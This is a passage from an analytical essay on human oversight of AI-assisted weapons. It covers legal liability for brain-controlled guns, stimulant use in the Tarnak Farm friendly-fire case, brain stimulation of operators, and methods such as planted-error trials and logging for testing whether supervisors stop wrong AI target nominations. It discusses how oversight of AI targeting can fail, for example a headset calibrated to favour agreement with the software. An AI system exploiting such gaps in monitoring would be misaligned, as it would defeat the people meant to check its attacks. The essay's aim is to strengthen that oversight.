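A one-way link that can only *stop* attacks would be easier to defend. Gielas describes experiments that correct robots using the brain's automatic response to a machine's mistake. If that response made a drone hold its fire, a false alarm would usually lose a target, whereas in Mode B it can kill the farmer. A false alarm could still be deadly if the drone was defending people against an incoming missile. The response can only help if the pilot's brain registers the mistake, so it would not stop an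 attack when the mistake looks convincing.

### Who would be guilty?

Suppose the gun in Mode B kills the farmer. To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor normally has to prove a guilty act and a guilty state of mind. White thinks both are in doubt. The brain activity that guides the weapon probably comes before the will to act, so it is unclear whether the operator has acted at all. For the same reason, it is hard to show that the operator meant to kill a civilian or consciously risked doing so.

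White proposes widening command responsibility so that those who approve such weapons would be criminally liable when the weapons create an unreasonable risk of war crimes. Noll agrees that prosecuting the operator would fail but calls the solution self-contradictory, because the doctrine holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. If the operator has committed no crime, the commander cannot be held responsible for one.

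Noll is right about current doctrine. But White's proposal is closer to punishing commanders for their own recklessness in approving the weapon, which doesn't require a guilty subordinate. The operator may not be entirely innocent either. An operator who switched on Mode B in a village, knowing its error rate, would be responsible for that earlier choice, like a drunk driver. Much would depend on whether the operator was free to refuse and whether anyone had disclosed the error rate.

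In Mode A the operator does have an intention, so the difficulty is proving what it was. Gielas points out that an accidental killing could result from the user's intention, a faulty device or a decoding error. Hacking is another possible cause. A guilty operator could blame the decoder, and an innocent one might be unable to prove it was at fault.

Gielas suggests that continuous records of brain activity could help investigators establish whether an act was deliberate. The records would have to include the raw signals, because a log that reads "fire command received" only records the decoder's interpretation. Even raw signals would show stress or overload more clearly than the operator's reasons. Gielas warns that such records would also expose a soldier's private mental states to the army. A hand-operated safety catch would provide simpler evidence by recording that the operator did something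 deliberate just before the shot.

Monitoring would also affect commanders' liability. For some war crimes, a commander is liable if they should have known what their troops were about to do. Lubell and Al-Khateeb observe that a commander who receives live data from soldiers' brains could more easily meet that standard. An officer who saw that an operator was overwhelmed and left the gun switched on would struggle to claim ignorance. *Neurotechnology & the law* (Lloyd and Lambert, September 2026) still describes profound gaps in the law on command responsibility and criminal liability for such technology.

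## Pilots on stimulants and operators under brain stimulation

The gun that Koecke reviewed takes commands from the operator's brain. Armed forces have much longer experience of changing the brain's condition, mainly by giving stimulants to tired pilots. Mantellassi and Madziwa count drugs, along with electrical, magnetic and ultrasound stimulation, as neuromodulation, which means deliberately altering nerve activity.

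The best-known dispute about such a drug followed the bombing of Canadian troops at Tarnak Farm, Afghanistan, in April 2002. No AI was involved, but lawyers argued in a military proceeding that a drug issued by the US Air Force had altered the judgement of the pilot who released the bomb.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April, Canadian infantry were training with live ammunition at a former al-Qaeda camp near Kandahar. Two F-16 fighters of the Illinois Air National Guard passed overhead, returning from a long patrol. Major William Umbach led the flight, and Major Harry Schmidt was his wingman. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002), which Canada's defence minister set up, found that the Canadians' weapons posed no threat to aircraft at that height. Neither pilot knew about the range or the exercise.

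The pilots noticed the firing about six hours into their flight. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Chronology of Events* gives the rest to the second, in Greenwich Mean Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:23:34 | Schmidt asks to attack with his cannon |
| 21:23:42 | A controller tells the flight to "standby" |
| 21:23:45 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to make sure the target is not friendly |
| 21:25:00 | The controller orders "hold fire" |
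| 21:25:04 | Schmidt reports artillery firing at them and invokes self-defence |
| 21:25:39 | Schmidt releases a 500-pound guided bomb |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits |
| 21:26:11 | The controller tells the flight to disengage: "Friendlies Kandahar" |

The bomb killed four soldiers and injured eight. Schmidt had far more time than an operator with a four-second stop button, and he also had a colleague urging caution and an order not to fire. The one fact he lacked reached him 32 seconds after he released the bomb.

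### The argument about the pills

Both pilots had taken dextroamphetamine in doses of 5 to 10 milligrams during the flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force May Have A Bitter Pill To Swallow In 'Friendly Fire'* (2003). Pilots called these tablets "go pills" and took sedatives, or "no-go pills", to sleep afterwards. The Air Force charged both men with manslaughter and assault. At a hearing in January 2003, Umbach's lawyer, David Beck, argued that the pills may have impaired the pilots' judgement, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*.

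Schmidt's lawyers, Gittins, Moushon and Key, were more specific in their *Appeal of Nonjudicial Punishment* (July 2004). They relied on an expert, Dr Lipman, to argue that the drug made Schmidt misjudge how long the firing lasted and act more quickly than he otherwise would have. They also argued that his decision was reasonable given what he knew. Go Flight Medicine's *Tarnak Farm* (2014) describes these two defences as seemingly contradictory, but they can both be true. If a drug makes a burst of fire seem longer than it was, a pilot's response can still be reasonable given what he perceived.

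The Pentagon's investigation ruled out stimulants as a factor, the Los Angeles Times reports, and Canadian investigators took the same view, according to *Amphetamines May Have Contributed To Friendly Fire Incident, Says ABC Report*. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Detailed Findings* instead stress expectation: Schmidt mistook a section of infantry for an anti-aircraft weapon that did not exist. The US-led board blamed a failure of flight discipline that broke the rules of engagement, and found that failings in the pilots' immediate command structures contributed, according to Kozaryn (2002), in *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*.

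Testimony at the hearing partly supports the investigators. The Times' *Defense Puts 'Go Pills' On Trial* (2003) reports that an official said stimulant use in combat was the Air Force norm. Brigadier General Stephen Sargeant, who led the American investigation, said that no other aircraft in the Afghan campaign had attacked immediately after spotting fire from the ground. If many of those other pilots had taken the same pills, the pills alone can't explain the bombing. They could still have made the difference for one tired pilot who already expected an ambush, but a single case can't show whether they did.

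No court tested Lipman's theory. In June 2003 Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson decided against a court-martial and reprimanded Umbach, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won’t court-martial F-16 pilots*. A year later Carlson found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* reports Carlson's view that Schmidt had used self-defence as a pretext, but does not mention the drug.

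The appeal went to General Hal Hornburg. Schmidt's lawyers objected that Hornburg was ultimately responsible for the order to use the drug and could not judge its effects neutrally. Hornburg denied the appeal on 3 August, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force general denies Schmidt appeal* (2004). Even if the decision was right, the objection was fair, because a finding that the pills had impaired Schmidt would also have counted against the command that supplied them.

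### Fatigue alters judgement too

The Air Force defends the pills by arguing that a pilot without them may be in a worse state. Go Flight Medicine quotes a January 2003 New York Times article on the evidence. In three studies, researchers kept helicopter pilots awake for 40 hours and then had them fly set manoeuvres, twice in simulators and once in the air. The pilots flew better on 10 milligrams of Dexedrine than on a placebo. At Columbia University, people who had just switched between night and day schedules did badly on tests of thinking and reaction time, but doses of 5 to 10 milligrams brought them back to their rested level. The psychopharmacologist Charles Schuster blamed the bombing on sleep deprivation rather than amphetamine.

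This is good evidence that a small dose restores basic performance. It is much weaker evidence about a decision to attack, because holding an altitude in a turn doesn't require interpreting flashes on the ground. Jon Morgenstern, an addiction researcher at Columbia, thought the drug might have made the pilots feel more threatened.

There is little evidence from real missions. GulfLINK's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications* (1996) reproduces an Air Force document stating that aircrews had used stimulants since the early 1960s with no reported problems, but that no data had been formally collected. In a survey after the 1991 Gulf War, 58 to 61 percent of the pilots who had used amphetamines considered them beneficial or essential, according to *The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations*. Those pilots could tell whether they had stayed awake but would have had difficulty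 noticing a change in their own judgement. *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* (2004), a study of 75 bomber pilots, attributes part of the controversy over stimulants to a shortage of combat data.

The Air Force said the pills had never caused an accident, whereas its own review found that fatigue was a factor in 101 accidents between 1977 and 1997. The comparison would be stronger if investigators had looked equally hard for both causes.

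For a tired pilot alone in an F-16, taking a stimulant is probably better than going without. The supervisor of a drone swarm usually sits on the ground, where a rested colleague can take over, so the case for a stimulant is much weaker. A commander may also respond to the drug's benefit by lengthening the shift, which leaves the operator dependent on the drug and no more alert at the end of the shift than before.

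### Electrical stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a current, usually 1 or 2 milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire, but it can change how readily they do. In a controlled study, some participants receive a sham version that feels similar at first and then fades out.

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their colleagues tested it on the kinds of work that supervisors do:

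- *Watching for rare events.* In *Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation* (2014), Nelson, McKinley and colleagues stimulated 19 people early or late in a long monitoring task. They detected more targets with the current than with the sham.
- *Staying alert without sleep.* McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2014) kept 30 people awake for 30 hours. Ten received 2 milliamps for half an hour, ten chewed caffeine gum and ten had neither. Stimulation prevented the decline in vigilance, and its benefits lasted for several hours.
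- *Multitasking.* In *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Multitasking Throughput Capacity* (2016), Nelson and colleagues gave ten people from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base the current and ten the sham while they handled several tasks at once. At the highest workload, the stimulated group processed about 1.3 bits of information a second and the sham group about 1.0.

A gain of 30 percent would matter a great deal to someone with a queue of targets, but groups of ten are too small to establish it. An experiment with two groups of ten needs an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and that is very large for a mental ability. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, only about one in ten such experiments would detect it, and those would greatly overestimate it. A reliable test for an effect that small needs about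 175 people in each group.

Later work gives reason for caution. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition, although critics disputed their method of pooling. Jacoby and Lavidor reported no benefit in *Null tDCS Effects in a Sustained Attention Task* (2018), though their study did not exactly repeat the Air Force experiments. Dedoncker and colleagues (2016) conducted a meta-analysis of stimulation to the same part of the frontal lobe as in the multitasking study. Healthy people responded slightly faster after it but no more accurately, which is of little help to an operator whose job is to catch mistakes.

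Stimulation that improves one ability can also impair another. In *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement* (2013), Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh trained 19 people on an invented set of number symbols for six days. Stimulating the parietal lobe, towards the back of the head, helped people learn the symbols but made them use the symbols less automatically. Stimulating the frontal lobe had the opposite effect. Steenbergen and colleagues (2016) found that a headset sold to the public made working memory worse. An operator whose detection improved under stimulation might therefore become worse at remembering which truck had turned in from the farm, and a vigilance test would not reveal it.

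### Stimulation triggered by the operator's own brain

In a closed-loop device, an EEG cap records the operator's brain activity, a program estimates alertness from it, and the device switches on the stimulating current when the estimate falls below a threshold. This could be useful in dull work. A supervisor whose mind wanders after three quiet hours has lost some of the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight, and well-timed stimulation might restore it.

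The way engineers calibrate the device can make the supervisor less independent of the system being supervised, even if nobody intends it. Suppose the company that makes the drone's targeting software also supplies the headset. Its engineers need examples of operators working well, so they record people reviewing practice targets and count fast, correct approvals as good performance. If they take the software's own classifications as the correct answers, they will calibrate the device to promote whatever brain state goes with quickly agreeing with the software.

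Hesitation could cause a similar problem. An operator who pauses to wonder about the pipes on a flatbed is doing the job properly, but a device that relies partly on response times could mistake the pause for drowsiness and turn on the current.

A force could reduce these risks by separating the targeting software from the stimulation system, so that the software cannot trigger the current. People outside the company should use an independent answer key to choose the threshold, then lock it before the shift. The operator also needs a switch to turn the current off, though some of the stimulation's effect may last for hours.

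### What an armed force would have to show

An operator on a drug or under stimulation could still be in control of a weapon, but the force would have to show that the operator still refuses wrongful attacks as often as a rested person does. As with targeting software, a better overall score can hide more wrongful approvals. Suppose five in every 100 proposed attacks are wrongful, and stimulation makes an operator more willing to approve without changing how well they can tell good proposals from bad ones:

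| | Without stimulation | With stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks stopped | 80% | 60% |
| Lawful attacks stopped by mistake | 25% | 10% |
| Decisions that were right | 75.3% | 88.5% |
| Wrongful attacks approved, per 100 proposals | 1 | 2 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is a real risk whenever most proposals are sound. Nelson and colleagues' vigilance study found changes in people's readiness to report a target as well as in their ability to detect one, which gives some reason to check for the pattern.

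Consent is harder to establish in the military than in a laboratory. The Air Force maintained that pilots took go pills voluntarily, after its doctors had tested their reactions on the ground. But according to the New York Times article, agreeing to carry the pills was one of the criteria commanders could use to approve a pilot for a mission. Pilots who refused could be barred from a mission, according to Dawn's *US pilots are drugged, says report* (2002), which relays reporting by The Independent. Schmidt's lawyers called the consent defective because the Air Force had not passed on a warning about hazardous activities. According to the manufacturer's literature, the drug may impair a patient's ability to operate machinery or vehicles.

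An operator's consent means little unless the operator knows about such warnings and can decline without losing the post or a promotion. A unit with no rested replacement cannot really offer that choice. Even freely given consent only makes it fairer to hold the operator responsible. The farmer in the valley, who never agreed to anything, depends entirely on the tests of judgement.

The force would also need a record of the operator's condition. The Canadian chronology gives the times of Schmidt's radio calls to the second, but not the time he took the pill. Mark Rosekind, a former head of fatigue research at a NASA centre, told the Los Angeles Times that the drug's effect would depend on how many doses the pilots had taken in the preceding weeks. A useful record would therefore cover sleep and doses over those weeks. For a headset, it would also include the raw EEG, the threshold and the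 timing of each pulse. If the manufacturer holds the only copy, an investigator who suspects the headset will have to ask the manufacturer for the evidence.

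## How to test whether a supervisor stops wrong attacks

An armed force that gives its supervisors a stimulant, a headset or a new targeting program needs to know how many wrong attacks the supervisors still stop. It can plant errors in an exercise and count how many each supervisor catches. This is more informative than a formula engineers have proposed for how much a person contributes to an outcome, because a supervisor can score well on the formula without stopping any wrong attacks.

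### A formula for the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define responsibility as a causal share, meaning how much of what happens depends on the person and not on the machine. An autonomous weapon is their worked example. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and *Z* the outcome, an attack or no attack. The human's share is then:

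responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about whether an attack will happen, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the machine's classification. If the supervisor always follows the machine, no uncertainty is left and the score is 0. If the supervisor's decisions are unrelated to the classification, the score is 1, or 100 percent.

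Suppose 100 vehicles drive through the valley, 50 launchers and 50 farm trucks. The software mistakes five trucks for launchers and five launchers for trucks. One officer corrects all ten mistakes. This officer overrules the software in one case out of ten, so *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits. Since half of the vehicles come under attack, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and the officer scores 47 percent.

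A colleague leaves the machine's ten mistakes uncorrected and reverses ten correct classifications, five of each kind. The colleague also scores 47 percent, but makes 20 wrong decisions, while the first officer makes none. An officer who tosses a coin for each vehicle scores 100 percent. This happens because the formula compares the outcome only with the machine's classification, not with what the vehicle really was.

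People sometimes score too high in this way. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to sort factory items into intact and defective ones by the height of a rectangle, while a red or green light showed a program's classification. Half the students had a version in which they could be right only about 69 percent of the time without help. When these students used a program that was right 87 percent of the time, the best strategy would have given them a responsibility score of 12 percent. Their average score was 46 percent, and they did worse than the program would have done alone, because they gave its classifications too little weight.

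The model is more useful as a warning about very low scores. Douer and Meyer calculate that the human share falls below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. They assume a supervisor who uses all the information perfectly and has the same priorities as the machine's designers. They conclude that a person has a significant share only by contributing something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. In Minab, a recent photograph of the school would have been such a source.

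The model also ignores time, workload and stress. Because it ignores time, it gives a human in the loop and a human on the loop the same score in some systems. But hesitation holds back an attack that needs the human's approval and lets through one that proceeds unless the human vetoes it, so a test has to include a time limit.

### Planting errors in an exercise

In a planted-error trial, the organisers add unlawful or mistaken targets to a realistic exercise and count how many of the attacks on them the supervisor stops. Supervisors know that the software can be wrong, but not when or how often. Engineers have long injected faults into systems to see whether anything detects them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) suggests injecting faults into the messages that AI programs pass to one another. Testers can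 alter a correct message from a clean run or replay a failure from an earlier trial.

Both methods would work for targets. The organisers could take a correct nomination and swap the launcher for a flatbed carrying pipes, or replay a case in which an old record lists a school as a military building. Some errors should appear only after approval, such as a bus that pulls up beside the target.

The organisers also have to count the lawful targets that the supervisor refuses. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong:

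| Supervisor | Wrong targets stopped, out of 10 | Lawful targets refused, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves almost everything | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses 60 percent at random | 6 | 54 |
| Checks the evidence | 6 | 9 |

Of ten wrong attacks, a supervisor who catches 10 percent lets nine go ahead, and one who catches 60 percent lets four go ahead. The careful supervisor refuses 60 percent of the wrong targets and 10 percent of the lawful ones. A supervisor who refuses 60 percent of all targets at random stops as many wrong attacks, but shows no ability to tell wrong targets from lawful ones.

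The responsibility formula would give all three supervisors 100 percent on this list. The machine has classified every item as a target, so its classification can't explain why a supervisor approves one and refuses another. To use the formula, testers would have to add the objects that the machine rejected to the list.

The remedy depends on why a supervisor failed to stop a wrong attack. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Experts could review each failure on the same screen with unlimited time. If they can't see the error either, the force needs a better picture. If they see it at once, the supervisor may need more time or training. If the supervisor pressed "stop" but the order arrived too late, the fault is in the link. The attack goes ahead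 in all three cases, so a total count of failures doesn't distinguish between them.

The organisers can use the same footage to measure the software's influence. They show the flatbed to one group of supervisors with a box around it and a score of 93 percent, and to another group without either. If 80 percent of the second group recognise a farm truck but only 50 percent of the first group do, the software's suggestion has lowered the recognition rate by 30 percentage points.

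To test a supervisor with planted errors, the organisers must know which attacks are wrong. This is easy when the target has been misidentified but hard when the question is proportionality, because military lawyers may disagree about whether destroying a launcher justifies an expected three civilian deaths. A trial can include extreme cases, such as an attack on a launcher with no rockets left beside a full apartment block, and count how many the supervisor judges correctly. For the cases in between, the organisers can only record the supervisor's reasons and ask lawyers whether they are defensible.

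### How many planted errors are enough

A supervisor who stops all 60 errors in a trial could still have a true miss rate of about 5 percent. If a supervisor misses a share *m* of errors, the chance of catching 60 in a row is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *m* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 0.049, and lower when *m* is higher, so 4.9 percent is the upper limit on the miss rate at 95 percent confidence. Three divided by the number of errors gives a quick approximation of this limit.

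| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A supervisor who catches 36 of 60 errors has an observed rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could be from about 47 to 71 percent. This range assumes that the errors are independent. If all 60 involve pictures of the same flatbed truck, the test mostly measures whether the supervisor can recognise that truck.

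Errors in the trial must also be rare, because people watch a reliable system less closely. If the real software is wrong in one nomination out of 50, a trial with one error in ten will probably make supervisors look better than they are. At the realistic rate, a trial needs 3,000 nominations to include 60 errors, which takes 100 hours at two minutes per nomination.

Twenty supervisors could share the work in five hours each, but each would then face only three errors. Someone who caught all three might still miss 63 percent of errors in the long run. A pooled trial can show whether a certain screen, time limit and number of drones usually let people catch mistakes, but establishing that a particular officer is fit for the job would take many more hours with that officer.

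### Conditions to vary

A result from a quiet room with a good connection says little about a command post under attack. The organisers should vary at least six conditions:

| Condition | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Time per decision | 5 seconds, 20 seconds, 2 minutes |
| Number of drones | 3, 20, 100 |
| Quality of the training labels | Checked by experts, majority vote of a crowd, deliberately flawed |
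| False commands from a brain–computer interface | None, 1 in 1,000 checks, 1 in 100 |
| Fatigue | Rested, end of a 12-hour shift, after a night without sleep |
| Link to the weapon | Steady, one message a minute, cut after the order |

The number of drones matters because fan-out, the number of robots a person can keep busy, doesn't measure how many attacks that person can judge. Tests with real brain–computer equipment must use a simulated gun.

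Six conditions with three settings each give 729 combinations, far too many to try. Software testers often reduce such a list so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once, which here takes only 12 runs. Those runs would show whether fatigue and a short time limit are worse together than either alone. They could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a tired supervisor with 100 drones and a bad link. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has confirmed that combinations of only a few conditions cause most failures in systems made of several AI agents. A separate run with the worst plausible combination would be a sensible addition.

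Dutch defence researchers have tried some of these conditions, though without counting planted errors. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues put eight soldiers on a treadmill in virtual reality to work with unarmed, dog-shaped robots after an explosion in a block of flats. The scenario included robots out of the soldiers' sight and a lost network connection. The soldiers felt less in control when they didn't know what an unseen robot was doing. Several said control was important but should not mean approving many of the robot's activities.

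The same work proposes three measures for laboratory tests: whether people feel in control, whether they have the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they afterwards find the team's decisions ethically appropriate. These measures can reveal a bad arrangement early and cheaply. But a test also needs to count errors, because a soldier who never learns that the target was a farmer may feel in control and approve of the decision afterwards.

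*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a paper on driving, sets out steps for comparing what people do with how much control they feel they have. It suggests also using such experiments to assess drivers and remote operators, but only with automation that supports human control, because otherwise the assessment may measure how well people cope with a bad system. Before an army fails an officer for missing errors within five seconds, it should check whether anyone can catch them in that time.

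### What to log

Trials are occasional, so a force also needs records from daily work. The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is hard to interpret because, as Richard and colleagues point out, it rises both when the software becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends recording the time spent on reviews and the reviewers' training. It cautions that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, so it recommends examining individual cases as well.

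For each nominated target, a useful log would contain:

- the pictures and scores on the screen, with the time of each picture
- the version of the software and any memory it has kept from earlier work
- which other sources the supervisor opened, and for how long
- the decision, the reason and the number of targets waiting
- when a stop order left the console and when it reached the weapon
- whether a superior overturned a refusal
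- the supervisor's hours on duty and recent sleep
- what investigators later found at the target

The last item is the most important and the most likely to be missing. Without it, nobody can tell from the log how many of the approved targets were farm trucks.

Sterz and colleagues' work on oversight suggests that requiring reasons only for refusals would discourage officers from refusing. The force could also require a short reason for a random sample of approvals. An answer such as "matched software" would suggest that the officer relied on the software's recommendation, and hundreds of such answers would be stronger evidence of this.

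A US Senate committee has approved text that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If near misses included wrong attacks that a supervisor stopped, the repository could supply realistic errors for later trials.

### What existing guidance asks for

Official guidance covers testing the machine in much more detail than testing its supervisor. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented military testing practices, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and called supervision the largest gap. Criteria for whether a supervisor has enough awareness, enough time and a manageable workload depend on human-factors methods, which exist but were outside the documents they reviewed. They argue that until there are agreed criteria, the promise of human oversight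 rests on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that the operator exercises oversight.

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational testing of weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that operators must have training in the system's limits and an interface "readily understandable to trained operators". Those requirements help supervisors catch errors, but a force could meet them without finding out how many errors its supervisors catch. Testers could measure this by planting errors in the operational tests, without waiting for a new directive.

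The Senate text would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Trials that take hundreds of hours of human work are an obvious place to save money.

British policy comes closer to measuring the person. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires human involvement that achieves meaningful human control of autonomous systems. Where software advises an operator, it also calls for the force to identify the operator's other sources of information, to understand how much the software may influence decisions. The comparison of footage with and without a box would measure that influence, but the passage doesn't prescribe a method. The ministry's general testing policy, *Test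 and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, covers how *equipment* performs under realistic conditions.

The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, among the points for reviewers to consider. When a person's approval is part of that mechanism, reviewers could reasonably ask for the person's failure rate too. A later report by the ICRC and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, summarised by Puscas, lists three practical means of control: limits on the weapon, limits on where it operates, and human supervision during use. Reviewers can check many of the limits in the weapon's settings and orders, but they have to test people to judge the supervision.

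Work published through NATO's research organisation is also mostly about what control should include. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) considers a list of features of control, including a human's ability to monitor a system's reliability and judge whether an attack is legal. It concludes that standard army procedures already give commanders an acceptable level of control. A planted-error trial could test that conclusion. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) is more cautious, describing meaningful human control as a requirement that nobody has yet turned into a validated interface. It schedules tests of override and abort, with real operators on representative missions, for 2029–2030. Those tests would come late, because armed forces are already using such systems.

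### From the exercise to the war

Even a well-designed exercise may not predict what supervisors do in war. People who know they are being tested may look for planted errors, and they aren't under fire or being pressed by a commander for more targets. These differences suggest that supervisors will catch fewer errors in combat, though some may take more care when the deaths are real. Without evidence from operations, a force can't tell how large either effect is.

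Organisers can make the test more like real operations by placing errors in long, ordinary training shifts and by including the supervisors' real commander, who may push back when they refuse an attack. They should not put false targets into a live queue unless a separate lock prevents the weapon from firing, because without the lock, an error that a supervisor misses could kill someone.

A good trial result also goes out of date. Richard and colleagues explain that an AI agent that keeps a memory can change its behaviour without a new software release. An enemy will also look for the kinds of mistake that supervisors miss. The force should therefore repeat the trial at fixed intervals and whenever logs from the field no longer resemble those from the trial. For example, if supervisors took a minute over each target in the trial but take eight seconds in the field, their trial score no longer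 applies.
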